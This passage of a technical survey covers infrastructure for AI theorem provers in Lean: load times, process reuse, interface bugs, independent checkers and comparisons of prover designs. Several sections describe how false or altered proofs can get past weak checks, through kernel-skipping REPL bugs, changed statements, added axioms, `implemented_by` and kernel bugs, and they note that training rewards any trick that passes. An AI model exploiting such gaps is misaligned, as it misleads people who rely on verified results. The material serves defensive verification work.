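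A warm REPL therefore already provides most of what snapshots do, except parallel branches within one process. Shen and Shi make this point about Pantograph, which runs tactics on a given state one at a time. In their example with seven tactics, running them in parallel was about 2.5 times faster, but the step takes only a second or so.

They also estimate how their method would compare with a program that keeps Mathlib loaded but elaborates the theorem again for every branch. Their example is a problem with 35 branches:

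| Method | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh build per branch | 2,641 s | Measured |
| Mathlib kept loaded, two workers | About 330 s | Estimated |
| Snapshots | 133 s | Measured |
| Snapshots, with Mathlib kept loaded between theorems | About 17 s | Estimated, not yet built |

Snapshots are only about 2.5 times faster than the program that keeps Mathlib loaded. The 20-fold speedup over fresh builds also overstates the advantage, because the fresh builds in this example ran one at a time, although the laptop could run two. With two workers, they would have needed 18 rounds of 75 seconds, or 1,350 seconds, which is ten times as long as the snapshot version took.

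The estimate of 18 to 735 seconds for the theorem body is even less reliable, because its two ends come from different methods. For the low end, Shen and Shi subtracted 60 seconds for the import from their fastest snapshot run, which took 78 seconds. For the high end, they subtracted the same 60 seconds from 795, the average seconds per round on a problem where the fresh builds took 11,127 seconds over 14 rounds.

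But the snapshot version also has to elaborate the theorem once. Shen and Shi report that this set-up, including the import, takes 78 to 235 seconds. If the import takes 60 of those, no theorem body in the test took much more than 175 seconds to elaborate. The rest of the 735 seconds presumably comes from the fresh builds. They also write compiled files, and two of them were competing for 8 GB of memory.

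### How long Mathlib takes to load

A minute to load Mathlib is plausible on a small laptop. van Doorn (2024), in *Slow startup time*, reported even longer load times, in addition to up to 49 seconds for Lean itself to start. tau (2025), in *Slow import*, spent almost eight hours rebuilding Mathlib on a 2020 MacBook Pro to try to speed up the import, but it didn't help.

The time to import Mathlib depends heavily on where its files are stored. Kantorov (2025), in *Lean's I/O usage while using Mathlib*, used a cloud machine that read Mathlib from a network disk. A log of a single import showed 87,974 file-lookup calls and 20,179 read calls. Moving Mathlib to the machine's own temporary folder made the import about 20 times faster. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), which describes an AI agent pipeline, reports separate times for the first load from disk and for later loads.

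| Report | Setting | Time for `import Mathlib` |
|---|---|---|
| van Doorn | Laptop | Up to 97 s |
| tau | 2020 MacBook Pro | Several minutes |
| Shen and Shi | MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory | About 60 s |
| Kantorov | Cloud machine, networked disk | 42 s |
| Kantorov | The same machine, temporary folder | 2 s |
| *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* | First load from disk | About 29 s |
| *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* | Later loads | 0.7 to 0.9 s |

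Most of this spread probably comes from the operating system's caching. Lean maps the `.olean` files into memory, and the system keeps them in spare memory afterwards, so a second import can avoid reading them from disk. A laptop with 8 GB has little spare memory while two builds run, which may be why Shen and Shi's builds kept taking the full minute.

Imports from a slow disk take much longer when many processes start at once. When Kantorov ran 128 Lean processes simultaneously, the import took up to 20 minutes. Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, found it odd to consider even a two-second import too slow for training, because the usual practice is to load the imports once per process and keep that process alive. Kantorov was concerned with checking whole proofs in plain Lean, with at least 32 attempts at each of 1.8 million statements. At two seconds per import, loading alone would take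 more than three CPU-years.

### Reusing processes that share imports

Whole-proof provers are the most exposed to this cost, because each proof they write is a separate file that begins with `import Mathlib`. The Kimina Lean Server, an open-source proof checker for reinforcement learning, avoids most of it by reusing processes. Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025), in *Kimina Lean Server*, describe how it handles a submitted file:

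1. It splits the file into a header, which contains only the imports, and a body with everything else.
2. It looks for an idle REPL process that has already loaded the same header.
3. If it finds one, it sends that process only the body. Otherwise a process has to load the header first.

The server keeps a limited number of processes in a least-recently-used cache. When it needs room, it drops the process that has gone unused the longest.

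On 9,419 proofs with 64 CPU cores, reusing processes cut the total time from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds, a 1.94-fold speed-up. Dos Santos and colleagues report this as a drop from 0.099 to 0.051 seconds per proof, which is the total time divided by the number of proofs. Because 64 proofs ran at once, each proof used about 6.3 seconds of core time without reuse and 3.3 seconds with it. Loading Mathlib therefore took about three seconds per proof on this server, a twentieth of the figure in the snapshotting study.

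A newer test had nearly the same result. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) compares the AXLE service with Kimina and with starting a new Lean process for every proof. All three checked the same 5,000 proofs, eight at a time, on an eight-core machine, and their verdicts were identical.

| System | Median time per proof | Time within which 90% of proofs finished | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
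| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |
| New Lean process per proof | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |

Keeping Mathlib loaded makes checking the median proof five to seven times faster but only doubles the number of proofs checked per second. A typical proof needs less than a second of checking, so loading Mathlib each time would take up most of its total time. A minority of slow proofs use most of the processor time, and skipping the load speeds them up only slightly.

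AXLE is slightly slower than Kimina on the median proof because it runs each request in its own isolated process. This isolation prevents a crash or changed setting in one request from affecting another. Kimina runs new proofs in REPL processes that have already run other people's code, which offers less protection.

*Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reusing the import saves more, about 10 seconds per check. That still leaves a wide gap between servers and the laptop.

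Neither Kimina nor AXLE keeps anything from inside a proof, so if a prover changes the last line of a long proof and resubmits it, Lean elaborates the whole body again. *LeanFlow* (Milikic, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanProbe, a tool for AI agents that handles this case. It prepares the context of a theorem once and then checks each new version of the proof in milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 seconds for running the whole file. In tests that worked through files of five declarations, LeanProbe took 2.3 to 4.8 seconds per file, compared with 23 to 68 seconds for repeated full runs.

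These results use a more realistic baseline and still support the idea behind snapshots. Reusing the context makes checks many times faster, but it saves about two seconds per check instead of a minute.

Lean's developers are working on the same problem. According to Ullrich, Lean already reuses its results for everything above an edit, and an extension to save them to disk is in progress. A search program that could load them might get reusable states without a modified copy of Lean.

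### Memory and cores

A Lean REPL process uses at most one CPU core, so a server needs about one process per core to use its full CPU capacity. Each process needs Mathlib, and at Shen and Shi's figure of 3 GB per process, 64 processes would take 192 GB. Dos Santos and colleagues ran their tests on a machine with 540 GB of memory and 72 virtual CPUs, or 7.5 GB per virtual CPU.

The 3 GB figure may be too high for a server running several processes, because the operating system can usually keep one copy of the library files in memory for all the processes that map them. Each process still needs its own memory for the data it builds up as it works, including stored proof states, and this data grows during a long search.

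Recent versions of Lean also need less memory to load Mathlib. A new module system lets each file mark which of its contents other files can see, and proofs are always private. Ullrich says that 64% of Mathlib's data is now private and the change cut the memory needed for `import Mathlib` by 48%.

Running more processes than there are cores doesn't increase throughput. On the eight-core machine, AXLE checked 2.09 proofs per second with either eight or 16 requests at a time, but the median time per proof rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds with 16. Adding cores speeds up checking, though with diminishing returns. Kimina ran 3.7 times faster on 32 cores than on 8, but only about 1.5 times faster on 64 than on 32.

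### Keeping the GPUs busy

The generator runs on GPUs and Lean on CPUs, so one side often waits for the other. The number of cores that Lean needs to keep up with the generator is easy to estimate:

```
cores needed = tactics per second × average seconds per tactic
```

If a generator writes 1,000 tactics per second and each takes 45 milliseconds to run, the prover needs 45 CPU cores to keep up. If one tactic in 100 instead runs for five seconds before a time limit stops it, the average rises to about 95 milliseconds and the prover needs about 95 cores, even though the typical tactic is as fast as before.

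Enough CPU cores for Lean are hard to fit into the same machine as the GPUs, so NanoProof separates the two. Kripner and Straka run LeanTree's pool of Lean processes on CPU-only machines, and a separate inference server passes each request for tactics to the first available GPU. While one search waits for Lean, the GPUs can generate tactics for others. Users who need more Lean capacity can add CPU machines without buying more GPUs.

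NanoProof's reinforcement learning run used eight GPUs and two CPU nodes. Kripner and Straka treat the CPU nodes as negligible when they compare NanoProof's computation with that of other provers. This is reasonable for counting arithmetic operations, since GPUs perform far more of them, but leaving out the CPUs understates the hardware a step-by-step prover needs. The experiments in the 2025 LeanTree paper by Kripner and colleagues used 450 CPU-hours and 59 GPU-hours, or nearly eight hours of CPU time for every hour of GPU time.

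Harmonic's prover uses CPU-only machines and a stateless interface like LooKeng's. According to *Aristotle* (2025), each request carries everything needed to rebuild a proof state, so Harmonic can add or remove machines as demand changes. But the process must rebuild the state before running the tactic, which is part of the overhead that snapshots and stored states avoid.

In whole-proof training, the GPUs can be left waiting while Lean checks an entire batch of proofs. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter prover on batches of 1,024 proofs. Their 64 Lean workers took about 420 seconds to check each batch, 40% of a 1,050-second training step. The workers already kept Mathlib loaded, so most of that time went to checking the proofs themselves.

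Milikic and colleagues moved some of the checking to the GPU by training language models to predict Lean's verdict. One model rejects proofs that look wrong, and another predicts the goal states and errors Lean would report for the rest. Together they matched Lean's verdict on 87.8% of 68,932 test proofs.

During training, Lean and the predictor work on the same batch at once. The predictor finishes after about 90 seconds. The program then keeps every verdict Lean has returned and uses predictions for the rest. This shortened the training step by about 31%. After one pass through the training data, the prover solved 62.2% of MiniF2F problems at pass@1, compared with 62.4% when every verdict came from Lean. At pass@32, it solved 72.4%, compared with 71.3%. Cutting Lean's time limit to 13 seconds per proof also brought checking down to 90 seconds, but gave lower scores on both measures.

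A predicted verdict is good enough for a training reward but can't establish that a theorem is proved, so Lean still has to check the final results. Adding CPU cores would be simpler. If the work divided evenly, about 300 Lean workers could check the batch in 90 seconds without predictions. The predictor makes the most sense for a group with spare GPU time but few cores.

Lean takes up a smaller share of the running time when the generator is slow. The agents in *Eureka* use large general-purpose models and share a pool of Lean workers with Mathlib already loaded. A single call can test up to 32 candidates. Checking takes more time than any other tool, but it accounts for less than a tenth of a single agent's running time. For a small tactic generator that answers in a fraction of a second, the same Lean delays would take up a much larger share.

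## Correct proofs rejected and false proofs accepted

A step-by-step prover's only evidence of whether a tactic worked is what the interface returns, so a faulty interface can reject a correct proof or accept an incorrect one.

In an evaluation, wrong rejections lower a prover's score and wrong acceptances raise it. These errors do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the generator trains on whatever the interface accepts. It never trains on correct tactics that the interface rejects, and after training on an incorrect proof it is likely to propose the same faulty steps more often.

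Search also makes wrong acceptances more common than their rate per tactic suggests. Suppose an interface wrongly treats one tactic in 100,000 as the end of a proof. If a search runs 10,000 tactics on a problem too hard for it, it has about a 10% chance of hitting such a tactic, and it stops at the first one.

### One short name, two definitions

Yang and colleagues measured how often lean-gym and LeanDojo reject correct proofs. They took a version of Mathlib that both tools supported and replayed all of its human-written tactic proofs in each one. lean-gym rejected 21.1% of the proofs. LeanDojo rejected 1.4%, all of which lean-gym also rejected.

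The cause was lean-gym's namespace error, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with a theorem about buffers, a data type in Lean 3's library. The theorem says that two ways of reading an element, `read` and `read'`, give the same result. Slightly abridged, the two settings look like this:

```
-- in the library
namespace buffer
theorem my_read_eq_read' ... : read b ⟨i, h⟩ = read' b i

-- in lean-gym
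open buffer
theorem my_read_eq_read' ... : read b ⟨i, h⟩ = read' b i
```

The human proof uses the tactic `unfold read`, which should replace `read` with its definition. But Lean 3 has two definitions with that short name, `buffer.read` and the unrelated `monad_reader.read`. Lean chooses `buffer.read` inside the `buffer` namespace, but it chose `monad_reader.read` when the namespace was only open. Lean can't unfold `monad_reader.read`, so the tactic failed and lean-gym rejected a correct proof.

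A prover that reproduced every human proof in this test would have scored 78.9% with lean-gym. A real prover might lose fewer points, because it could find another proof or write `buffer.read` in full, but it would then be learning to work around lean-gym, which doesn't help in ordinary Lean. The errors depend on which names clash, so they are spread unevenly and could distort comparisons between areas of Mathlib as well as the total score.

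The 1.4% figure applies only to Lean 3. LeanDojo's documentation sorts the remaining errors into a few categories and notes that its developers did not repeat the analysis on Lean 4. The figure doesn't apply to LeanDojo-v2 either, because that package runs tactics through Pantograph. The test is easy to repeat with any interface, since it needs only human proofs that already compile.

### Proofs that skipped the kernel

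Wrong acceptances are harder to measure, because nobody has a ready-made collection of bad proofs that resemble a prover's output. Kripner and Straka came across theirs while building NanoProof. Their prover found 12 incorrect proofs for MiniF2F validation problems, and the Lean REPL's tactic mode accepted all of them. One was for this problem:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_422 (x : ℝ) (σ : Equiv ℝ ℝ)
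  (h₀ : ∀ x, σ.1 x = 5 * x - 12)
  (h₁ : σ.1 (x + 1) = σ.2 x) : x = 47 / 24
```

Here σ is an invertible function on the real numbers, `σ.1` is the function itself and `σ.2` is its inverse. The theorem is true. The inverse of 5x − 12 is (x + 12)/5, so the second hypothesis becomes 5(x + 1) − 12 = (x + 12)/5, which gives x = 47/24.

The prover's proof does none of this algebra explicitly. It substitutes the formula for σ into the second hypothesis, assumes that x is not 47/24, and leaves the rest to `simpa`, a variant of `simp`. When Lean compiles the proof as ordinary code, it reports "don't know how to synthesize placeholder", which means it can't fill a gap in the proof. In the old version of the REPL, tactic mode missed the gap because it did not use the kernel to check the terms that tactics assign to holes.

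If the 12 proofs were for 12 different problems, they would have added 4.9 percentage points to the validation score, more than twice the gain Kripner and Straka measured from their method for avoiding duplicate tactics. An undetected interface bug could therefore easily be mistaken for a successful new technique.

### Checking only the new part

On April 10, 2025, the REPL's maintainers published a fix that passes the full proof term to the kernel after each tactic. According to Kripner and Straka, the fix removed all the wrong acceptances but introduced wrong rejections in proofs that branch.

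The trouble starts when a proof splits into parts that a prover works on separately. The usual way to state an intermediate claim k in the REPL's tactic mode is `have k := sorry`, which fills the main goal with this term:

```
(fun k ↦ ?main) sorry
```

The part in parentheses is a function that turns a proof of k into a proof of the main goal. Lean applies it to a proof of k that is still missing. The REPL lets the caller work on `?main` and on the `sorry` independently, but it doesn't copy the result of one branch into the other. Suppose the prover finds a correct proof `p` of k and a correct proof `m` of the main goal:

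| Finished branch | Full term as that branch has it | What the kernel finds |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of k | `(fun k ↦ ?main) p` | An open hole |
| Main goal | `(fun k ↦ m) sorry` | A `sorry` |

Neither branch ever contains the correct term, `(fun k ↦ m) p`, so the kernel check fails for the rest of the proof. This would be a serious problem for factorised search, which splits proofs whenever it can.

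Kripner and Straka's interface, LeanTree, has the kernel check only the terms that the latest tactic put into holes. In the example, the kernel checks that `p` is a proof of k and `m` is a proof of the main goal given k. Neither check depends on the other branch. The whole term is then correct, because filling a hole with a term of the right type can't make the surrounding term wrong.

LeanTree's method is also faster because it checks only the new pieces of the proof term, while the REPL checks the full term after every tactic. If a proof has 30 tactics and each adds a piece of the same size, the REPL checks 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 pieces and LeanTree checks 30. In general, the REPL's work grows with the square of the proof's length, and LeanTree's grows in proportion to the length.

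### Compiling the finished proof

Incremental checking is new code that could have bugs, so Kripner and Straka's final compilation of every proof as standalone code still matters. That compilation rejects any proof like the one for `mathd_algebra_422`, even if the interface accepted it during the search.

Compiling finished proofs keeps false ones out of the score, but the prover can still lose theorems. A search normally stops when no goals are left, so if it stops at a false proof, the prover may miss a theorem that it could have proved with a few more steps. A prover can avoid this by resuming the search after a failed check. The final check also doesn't recover correct proofs that were wrongly rejected earlier, because they are never compiled.

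A proof that compiles can still be incomplete or depend on extra assumptions. Lean's editor marks a proved theorem with blue double check marks, and according to the Lean Language Reference, these appear even if an earlier lemma that the proof uses contains `sorry`. This is a risk with provers that write their own lemmas. The command `#print axioms` catches this, and for a sound proof it should list no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Any other name means the theorem depends on an extra assumption, and an author who can add axioms can prove anything.

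One of these extra axioms may be legitimate. The option `decide +native` proves a claim by running compiled code, which is fast but requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. In versions up to 4.28.0, such proofs show the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. Checkers that work outside Lean can't verify these proofs because they don't have the compiler.

The statement may also have changed. A file could contain a theorem with the right name but an added hypothesis that makes it easy to prove. It could also change how Lean interprets the text of the statement, so that the theorem looks the same but means something different. This is mainly a risk with models that write or edit whole files, because a step-by-step prover only sends tactics for a fixed theorem.

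### Independent checkers for AI-written proofs

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model can produce such proofs without bad intentions. NanoProof's search found its 12 bad proofs just by trying many tactics and keeping those the REPL accepted.

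The reference describes four levels of checking, each of which also covers what the levels above it in this table cover:

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Finds missing steps and `sorry` in the theorem itself | The imported files are honest |
| `#print axioms` | Finds `sorry` in earlier lemmas, and added axioms | The imported files are honest |
| `lean4checker` | Finds theorems that a program added without a kernel check | The compiled files are well formed, and nothing has changed the statement's meaning |
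| Comparator | Finds altered statements and protects against code that attacks the checker | The original statement is right, and the sandbox and kernel work |

Comparator is the check that the reference recommends for any proof that might be malicious. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and the prover supplies a solution file. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the process:

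1. Build both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the computer.
2. Export the results to a plain format outside Lean's own compiled files.
3. Compare every definition that the challenge statement uses with the version in the solution.
4. Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Send the solution's definitions and proofs through the kernel again.

This needs a trusted copy of the challenge file. Compiling the solution could let its code alter the challenge, so the user must not compile it beforehand.

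Comparator gives weaker guarantees when the solution has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Reservoir's example is a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must define a proposition, intended to be `True` or `False`, and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. A solution could define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to check the definition.

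Faster tools leave out some of these protections. AXLE's `verify_proof` compares a proof with a formal statement but trusts the Lean process in which the submitted code runs. Axiom Math's *verify proof* acknowledges that a clever adversary could use this to make an invalid proof look valid, and recommends slower, isolated checkers for untrusted code. SafeVerify works on compiled files and doesn't detect some keywords, such as `implemented_by`, which substitutes different code for a definition when a program runs.

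Prover developers can sensibly use a fast check during training and Comparator for the results they report. The fast check still has to be fairly good, because the prover is rewarded for any trick that gets past it.

### Bugs in the kernel

All of these checks rely on a kernel, and kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed Lean's official kernel because of a bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's current version no longer had.

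A separate kernel protects against bugs in Lean's official kernel only if it is up to date and was written independently. *Lean4Lean* (2024) introduced a kernel written in Lean as part of an effort to bring back external checkers, but it ported the buggy part of the official kernel's code, so it had the same bug. According to Lean's release notes, some recent kernel bugs also affected Comparator unless the user turned on an external checker such as nanoda, which is off in Comparator's sample configuration.

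Lean has since made such cross-checks much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a command in version 4.35.0 that exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Unlike Comparator, `lake check` has no separate challenge file, so it doesn't check that a theorem states what the user asked for.

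Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the July bug. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust as con-ron, which relies on a different compiler.

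These checks are quick enough for routine use. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, but de Moura warns that the current approach doesn't scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Lean's Kernel Arena tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs that they should reject and 150 valid ones that they should accept. The official kernel gets all 247 right. Nanoda and lean4lean also reject all the invalid proofs, while a few of the more experimental checkers accept some.

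In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to, and he considers that danger theoretical so far. AI models have, however, helped people find real Lean bugs. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

### Proving the wrong statement

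None of these tools can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a small demonstration using the Goldbach conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. His version replaces the exact equality with a subtraction on natural numbers, which in Lean gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 6 − 20 = 0. A condition like p + q − n = 0 therefore holds for p = q = 3 and every even n from 6 upwards.

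Karazoupis submitted his proof to Comparator Live, and all six of its kernel checks correctly accepted it, since the statement he submitted is true. However, that statement is not the Goldbach conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers he tested, 3 + 3 is the correct sum only for 6.

He made this mistake on purpose, but it also happens by accident. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give examples of AI systems mistranslating ordinary mathematics into Lean. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the Lean proof of its own statement, but it means Lean has not checked the written argument.

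They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical language in general is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This rules out a universal automatic translator, but a mathematician can still read one theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

People can check the statements in a benchmark such as MiniF2F once, and every later prover benefits. Autoformalised statements get much less scrutiny because there are so many of them. A mistranslated statement does limited harm in training, where a proof of the wrong theorem can still be valid, but it matters a great deal when someone announces a result. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that AI-written code needs tests before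 anyone relies on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet tested it systematically.

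## Step-by-step provers compared with whole-proof models and agents

A step-by-step prover needs mined training data, a reliable interface to Lean and a search procedure, but its generator always works from the true proof state. For example, after `unfold gcd` in the proof of `gcd_self`, Lean returns the goal `gcd ((n + 1) % (n + 1)) (n + 1) = n + 1`, and the generator only has to choose a tactic for it.

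A whole-proof prover starts from the theorem statement alone, so it has to predict the goal left by each step before it can write a useful next line. Kripner and colleagues point out that one model must therefore both choose steps and simulate Lean. A mistake in the simulation can ruin every line after it. However, writing a whole proof is ordinary text generation, so anyone with access to a strong language model can ask it for a proof and compile the answer. Whole-proof provers therefore benefit from each new general model straight away.

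The *Seed-Prover* team adds that step-by-step provers exchange such small pieces with Lean that the model often has no room for high-level reasoning.

### What the proof state is worth

In 2025, Kripner and colleagues tested the value of the proof state by using one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma from 2023, in several ways. When Llemma worked one tactic at a time, it made ten separate attempts at each theorem, with up to 25 tactics per attempt and no backtracking. The table shows average scores on the MiniF2F test problems over five runs.

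| How Llemma worked | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| One tactic at a time, with Lean's proof state | 18.4% |
| Whole proof at once | 9.6% |
| One tactic at a time, without the proof state | 5.3% |

Without the proof state, the model did worse generating one tactic at a time than writing the whole proof. Adding the proof state more than tripled the step-by-step score. The original Llemma paper had earlier reported 26.2% with best-first search, which suggests that backtracking also helps.

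Llemma is a weak model by current standards, and it didn't reason at length before answering. A newer whole-proof model can work out the intermediate goals in its reasoning, so it may lose less by not getting them from Lean. *Seed-Prover* reports that whole-proof models with long reasoning substantially outperform step-by-step provers, but the comparison is between different models with different budgets. Nobody seems to have repeated the Llemma test with a strong reasoning model.

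### Whole-proof provers that revise

Leading whole-proof provers now use Lean while developing a proof, not only to check the finished one. Seed-Prover writes several lemmas before the main theorem, and Lean can compile each one separately. If one fails, the others are still usable. The system can also combine lemmas from different attempts. The model then revises its proof using Lean's error messages, the lemmas it has proved and its own summary of earlier attempts.

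Seed-Prover has three settings. The lightest makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, for a total of 64 to 256 whole proofs. With this setting it proved a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad that had needed 8,192 attempts without revision. The medium setting adds a separate round of revision for each difficult lemma.

In the heaviest setting, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about a problem. For an equation with an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, and over several days it collects thousands of proved lemmas for the final proof. This is also a search, over lemmas instead of tactics. Every later attempt can use a proved lemma, much as a closed goal stays closed in factorised search.

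### Scores on MiniF2F

Kripner and Straka collected most of the scores below to compare with NanoProof. The row for Wang and colleagues' prover comes from their own paper.

| Prover | Design | MiniF2F test | What the score allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof, 1 billion parameters | Factorised tactic search | 50.8% | pass@16, 512 search steps per attempt |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.7 billion | Factorised tactic search | 79.9% | pass@32, up to 8,192 search steps per attempt |
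| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion | Best-first tactic search | 82.4% | All attempts pooled |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion | Best-first tactic search | 86.1% | All attempts pooled |
| The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Tactic search on planned subgoals | 95.1% | Repeated planning and search |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 88.1% | pass@32 |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs with revision | 99.6% | Many revisions per attempt |

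The scores are not strictly comparable, mainly because an attempt can involve almost any amount of work. NanoProof's 16 attempts allow 8,192 search steps per problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2's 32 attempts are 32 written proofs. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a harder benchmark. Two systems have pass@1 scores, but within the single attempt one can revise its proof plan up to 16 times and the other can go through up to 50 rounds of proving and checking.

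The provers also differ in their Lean versions and starting points. NanoProof was trained from scratch, whereas BFS-Prover started from a model that had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Kripner and Straka add that outsiders cannot check whether those tokens include MiniF2F problems.

MiniF2F leaves little room to compare the top systems in the table. Each of its 244 test problems is worth 0.4 percentage points. Seed-Prover missed one problem, and BFS-Prover-V2 with its planner missed 12. Moalla and colleagues left MiniF2F out of their tests because current models solve nearly all of it.

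Scores on PutnamBench, which has 672 Lean problems, have also risen quickly. In June 2025, the best result Kripner and colleagues cited was 7.2% in 1,024 attempts. By the end of September 2026, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems on the public leaderboard reported solving all 672. AlphaProof scored 56%, and Kripner and Straka say NanoProof isn't yet strong enough for these problems.

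### How much computation each prover used

Kripner and Straka also estimated the total computation behind several provers. They multiplied the reported hardware time by each chip's nominal speed, in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). ABEL, for example, trained for 96 days on one A100 GPU or the equivalent:

```
96 days × 86,400 s × 312 TFLOPs per second ≈ 2.6 × 10⁹ TFLOPs
```

| Prover | Estimated TFLOPs | Relative to NanoProof |
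|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 3.8 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| ReProver | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 3 |
| ABEL | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 7 |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 90 |
| BFS-Prover | At least 7.6 × 10¹¹ | At least 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whole proofs | About 10¹³ | About 26,000 |
| AlphaProof | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 63,000 |

NanoProof scores higher on MiniF2F than HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL, the two systems closest to it in design, so it is more efficient. Its compute total includes the final evaluation, which theirs leave out, but not the work of formalising its training statements, which another group had already done.

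AlphaProof used about a third of its total compute to formalise practice problems and 40% for extra training on individual test problems, at 500 chip-days each. NanoProof does neither, and the ratio of 17,000 excludes both because it covers only reinforcement learning. AlphaProof is also a far stronger prover, and nobody knows what NanoProof would score with 17,000 times its compute.

The figures for BFS-Prover and ReProver depend mostly on whether pretraining is counted. Nearly all of BFS-Prover's total comes from pretraining the general model it started from. Including this makes sense when estimating what it takes to build a prover from nothing. But a group that downloads the model doesn't have to repeat its pretraining, and thousands of others also use the model.

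### Agents that edit Lean files

An agent, in this setting, is a language model that works in a loop: it edits a Lean file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Many agents reach Lean through its language server, the program that supplies errors and proof states to an editor. A tool called Lean-LSP-MCP lets a model call this server directly. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on checking reformulated optimisation problems, describes its main functions:

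- `lean_goal` returns the goal at a given place in the file.
- `lean_diagnostic_messages` returns the file's errors and warnings.
- `lean_multi_attempt` tries several tactics at one place and returns the new goals for each.
- `lean_hover_info` shows the definition behind a name.

These functions let a general model see the true proof state without any mined data. `lean_multi_attempt` works much like expanding a state in a tactic search, except that the agent chooses which tactics to try and when. The interface requires tracking file positions, which is awkward for a search program but no obstacle for an agent that is already editing the file.

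Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple agent, AxProverBase, and tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems, adding its parts one at a time. Letting the model revise its proof after reading Lean's errors gave the largest improvement. Memory of earlier attempts gave the second largest, and tools for searching Mathlib added less. The best form of memory was a short set of notes that the model rewrote after each attempt. With these notes, the agent proved 7% more theorems than with a record of its last five attempts, at 20% lower cost.

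Moalla and colleagues' agent, h1, makes smaller changes between checks:

1. The model edits a proof file, and Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and open goals.
2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib, look up definitions or test a fragment in the REPL.
3. When the model submits the file, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate checker compares the proof with the original statement.
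4. If the checker rejects it, another call to a language model condenses the work into notes on what is proved and what failed. The loop then restarts with the current file and those notes.

It runs until the checker accepts the proof or the problem's dollar budget runs out. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of the 100 PutnamBench problems, compared with 18 for AxProverBase. AxProverBase writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback, which probably explains part of the gap. But 42.2% of its failed compilations had a simpler cause, an import that doesn't exist.

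Without the search tools, the REPL and the language server, h1 solved 49 problems. Restoring the REPL or any one search tool recovered most of the loss, so having some way to look things up matters more than which one. h1 solved 50 problems when limited to one turn between summaries, 72 with ten turns and 60 with 200. Long histories seem to make the model less effective, even though rereading them is cheap.

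These tests show that a strong general model still gains a lot from frequent, small exchanges with Lean, which is the main idea behind step-by-step proving. They don't isolate the value of the proof state, because even the stripped-down h1 gets the open goals after each edit.

### The strongest results of late 2026

The clearest success for agents is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude agents formalise the proof in Lean, which took eleven days. People set some priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the theorem's one-line statement. The agents built on Mathlib and on two earlier human projects about the theorem.

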